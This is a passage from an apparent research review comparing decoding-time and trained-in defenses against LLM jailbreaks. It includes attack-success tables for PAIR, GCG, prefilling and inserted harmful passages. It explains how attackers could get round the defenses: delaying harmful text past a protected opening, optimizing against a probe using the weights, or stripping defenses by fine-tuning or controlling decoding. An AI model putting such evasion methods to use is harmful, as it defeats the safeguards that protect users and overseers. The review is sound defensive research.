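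*JailbreakBench* (2024) includes a larger comparison, but its attacks are not adaptive, because the prompts were all made for the undefended models. The comparison is also not independent, because all four people who wrote SmoothLLM helped write *JailbreakBench*. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), has a chapter on each paper. The table gives attack success without and with SmoothLLM, using ten copies of each prompt with 10% of characters swapped.

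| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69% → 55% | 0% → 0% | 71% → 5% | 34% → 19% |
| GCG | 80% → 4% | 3% → 0% | 47% → 0% | 4% → 4% |
| Handwritten template | 90% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Random search | 89% → 68% | 90% → 0% | 93% → 4% | 78% → 56% |

*JailbreakBench* calls this possibly the simplest kind of evaluation and notes that it gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. The bound is already high for Vicuna, on which a template from a public website worked 73% of the time.

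### Must a defense of the first tokens fail?

SafeDecoding acts on the first two tokens of an answer and RESTA on the first 20. Such a defense is certain to fail against harm later in the answer only if it stops acting after the opening, the model continues harmful text once it has begun, and an attacker can get such text to begin late.

SafeDecoding and RESTA are designed to stop acting after the opening of a response. There is also good evidence that models continue harmful text. When Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage into a refusal, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma 2 9B then produced harmful output more than 75% of the time. Even ten inserted tokens could redirect a response.

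Lyu and colleagues trace this weakness to a lack of training signal at later tokens. If the model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the usual loss is $-\log p$, and its derivative with respect to that token's logit $z$ is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = -(1-p)$$

If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 2%, the signal is 0.98. A later token with a probability of 99% gives a signal of only 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that training leaves later tokens nearly unchanged if the base model is almost certain of them, the learning rate is small enough, and the gradients meet some limits. In their measurements, however, they treat probabilities of around 50% as high. At that level the signal is about half its maximum, so training should still change the later tokens somewhat.

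*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* supports this qualification with measurements of tokens 20 to 100 in unsafe answers. Ordinary preference training lowered the log-probability of each token by 3.3 on average, which divides its probability by about 27. The staged version lowered it by 9.0, which divides the probability by about 8,100. Later tokens therefore have some protection, but a model that avoids one harmful wording may still use another.

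The weakest premise is that an attacker can always make harmful text begin late in a response. The insertion attack writes into the model's response, which a chatbot user normally cannot do. With prompts alone, the attacker has to get the model to refuse at first and then comply. Xu and colleagues saw this in 31 of 250 answers, using attacks that were not designed to cause it.

SecureSD provides a more direct test because the attack on it tried to delay harmful output until after the protected opening. The attack succeeded only two to three percentage points more often than it did against the large models alone. This test used prompt injections and a protected opening of 12 tokens, so the result may not carry over to jailbreaks of SafeDecoding.

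The objection therefore holds when an attacker can write into the response. Otherwise, the model's tendency to continue earlier text keeps a harmful answer going, but it also helps a refusal continue after the defense has stopped acting. Experiments are needed to measure how often a prompt can overcome that tendency, and nobody seems to have run an adaptive one for SafeDecoding.

### Covering the whole response

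A defense can also keep acting until the answer ends. Applying SafeDecoding at every token would require running a second model for the whole answer and, as Xu and colleagues expected, make the answers too cautious. Checking the answer at intervals takes much less computation.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues propose such a check in *Any-Depth Alignment*. Chat models mark the start of each assistant turn with special tokens, and safety training repeatedly pairs these tokens with refusals. At regular intervals, the system makes a temporary copy of the conversation and adds these tokens after the unfinished answer. One version lets the model write up to 20 more tokens and stops the original answer if they contain a refusal. The other applies a linear classifier, or probe, to the hidden states at the added special tokens.

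The probe classified harmful and harmless answers with more than 99.5% accuracy on validation data. States at the last ordinary token separated the two kinds of answer much less clearly, and in the example shown for Llama 3.1, the separation weakened as the answer grew. This seems to conflict with TrajGuard, which relies on states at ordinary tokens becoming more revealing as the answer grows. TrajGuard may still have worked because it combines several layers and smooths over several tokens.

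Each use of the probe takes about as much computation as generating one more token, because the system reuses what the model has already computed. Checking every 25 tokens adds about 4% to the computation needed to generate the response. For a 10,000-token response, a guard model that rereads the whole text needs nearly 500 milliseconds, compared with about 25 milliseconds for the probe. Streaming guards can be faster than guards that reread the text, since they can process each new token as it arrives.

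Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested four prompt attacks, GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, against Gemma 2 9B. With the probe, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time on average, down from more than 50%. They counted an attack as stopped if any check raised an alarm, so users may see some harmful text before the alarm unless the operator holds it back. They report no attack designed to evade the probe. An attacker with the weights could include the probe's score in the search for a prompt, as with the other monitors that read internal states.

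Training can also cover the whole response. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from harmful passages inserted at different points in a refusal. They chose the position where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text. They compared this method with ordinary refusal training and with recovery training that puts harmful text only at the start. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI for harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

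| Training | Inserted passage, 25 | Inserted passage, 100 | Prefilling, 25 | Prefilling, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Recovery from the start | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Recovery from any position | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Recovery from any position greatly improved resistance to inserted passages but gave no further improvement against prefilling. It also lowered GCG's success rate on HarmBench requests from 34.5% to 2.5%. The 34.5% is for the original model, so some of the gain may come from additional refusal training of any kind. Lyu and colleagues present the method as a first attempt, and Qi and colleagues similarly warned that future adaptive attacks might defeat their own recovery training.

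### Trained and decoding-time defenses on the same model

A few studies compare the two kinds of defense on the same model and attacks, and the table gives attack success rates from two of them. Mia and colleagues do not make this comparison, because their common test covers only defenses that act when the model answers.

| Model and attack | Trained defense | Decoding-time defense |
|---|---|---|
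| Llama 2 7B, prefilling | Recovery training, 10.0% | SSD, 9.7% |
| Vicuna-7B, prefilling | Recovery training, 25.5% | SSD, 14.6% |
| Mistral 7B, average of five tests | Circuit breakers, 11.2% | Hidden-state monitor, 14.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, average of five tests | Circuit breakers, 3.1% | Hidden-state monitor, 6.8% |

In a third comparison, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues prefilled 500 harmful tokens and measured how often each defense led to a refusal or an alarm. The ranges cover four sets of harmful requests, and the last column shows false refusals or alarms on XSTest.

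| Defense on Gemma 2 9B | Prefilling attacks stopped | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, short continuation | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |

The XSTest figures for the probe and the guard seem to count only their own alarms, so users would also get the model's own refusals. The paper says recovery training substantially increases over-refusal, but here the rate was slightly below the original model's.

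The measures also differ, because the researchers searched the trained model's next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, while the probe only had to raise an alarm. Such phrase matching can be unreliable. In *JailbreakBench*, it agreed with human experts on only 56% of 300 examples, compared with 90.7% for Llama 3 70B as the judge. Still, recovery training gave no protection against AutoDAN, which succeeded 94% of the time on the retrained Gemma and 92% on the original.

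In all three studies, the researchers' own method did best. None of the comparisons used attacks designed for both defenses, so they do not show which family would better withstand an attacker who adapts.

The same attack can test the two kinds of defense differently. When researchers run GCG on a model with a trained-in defense, the search automatically optimizes against that defense because it is part of the weights. A prompt optimized on an undefended model is not adapted to a decoding-time defense, so equal success rates can make the decoding-time defense look stronger than it is.

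### Strengths and weaknesses of each family

| Question | Decoding-time defenses | Adversarial training and circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| How well do they resist adaptive attacks? | Results range widely, and several have had no such test | Circuit breakers failed every time in one study, and adversarial training needs more tests |
| What does each answer cost? | From about 4% more for an occasional probe to ten full answers for SmoothLLM | Nothing extra after training |
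| How easy is a repair? | The operator can often change a threshold or a separate guard | The developer has to retrain and recheck the model |
| What happens to harmless requests? | SafeDecoding raised over-refusal from 2.4% to 15.6% on one model and not at all on another | Circuit breakers raised refusals from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3 |
| Can someone with the weights remove them? | Yes, by leaving them out | Yes, usually by further training |

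Wang, Xu and colleagues note that decoding-time methods usually work with many models, but some parts depend on the model. SafeDecoding needs a suitable expert model, and a probe needs hidden states like those it was trained on.

A new model version can also change how well the whole system resists attacks. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on a later point release. One-shot persuasion, the attack that took the least effort in the study, rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on the point release. Much of Fable 5's apparent robustness to adaptive search came from declining to engage at all. Operators therefore have to repeat both the attacks and the tests on harmless requests after each update.

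Neither kind of defense gives a developer lasting control over weights that other people can download. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who runs the model can switch off their checks. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026), Zhang, Lu and Li found that someone who controls decoding can also use it to weaken refusals.

Even ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally remove a trained-in defense. Gemma 2 with recovery training stopped 90% of 100-token prefilling attacks at first, but only 10% after 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions. The Any-Depth probe still stopped more than 99% after 1,000 such steps, and about 90% after training on harmful data. This could help a company that lets customers fine-tune its hosted models, because the company would still control the probe.

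### Using both

An operator can combine training with a decoding-time defense. If each lets 20% of attacks through, the combination lets through 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% when their failures are independent, but still 20% when they fail on the same attacks. An adaptive attacker searches for prompts that beat both, so tests with static attacks can overstate the combination's strength.

Combining defenses can also increase false refusals. If two defenses each wrongly refuse 2% of harmless requests, the combination wrongly refuses between 2% and 4%, depending on how much the errors overlap.

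Combining defenses can help. Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of the replayed bounty attacks on a safety-trained model from 14% to 0.5%. However, they did so mostly by checking the input, and the prompts did not adapt during the replay. Nasr and colleagues found that their adaptive attacks still worked against several detectors combined. Human testers also broke Cygnet, which combines circuit breakers with other controls, on most requests.

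No one appears to have published an adaptive test of SafeDecoding, a smoothing vote or a reset token added to a model with circuit breakers or adversarial training, so it is unknown how much the failures of these particular defenses overlap.
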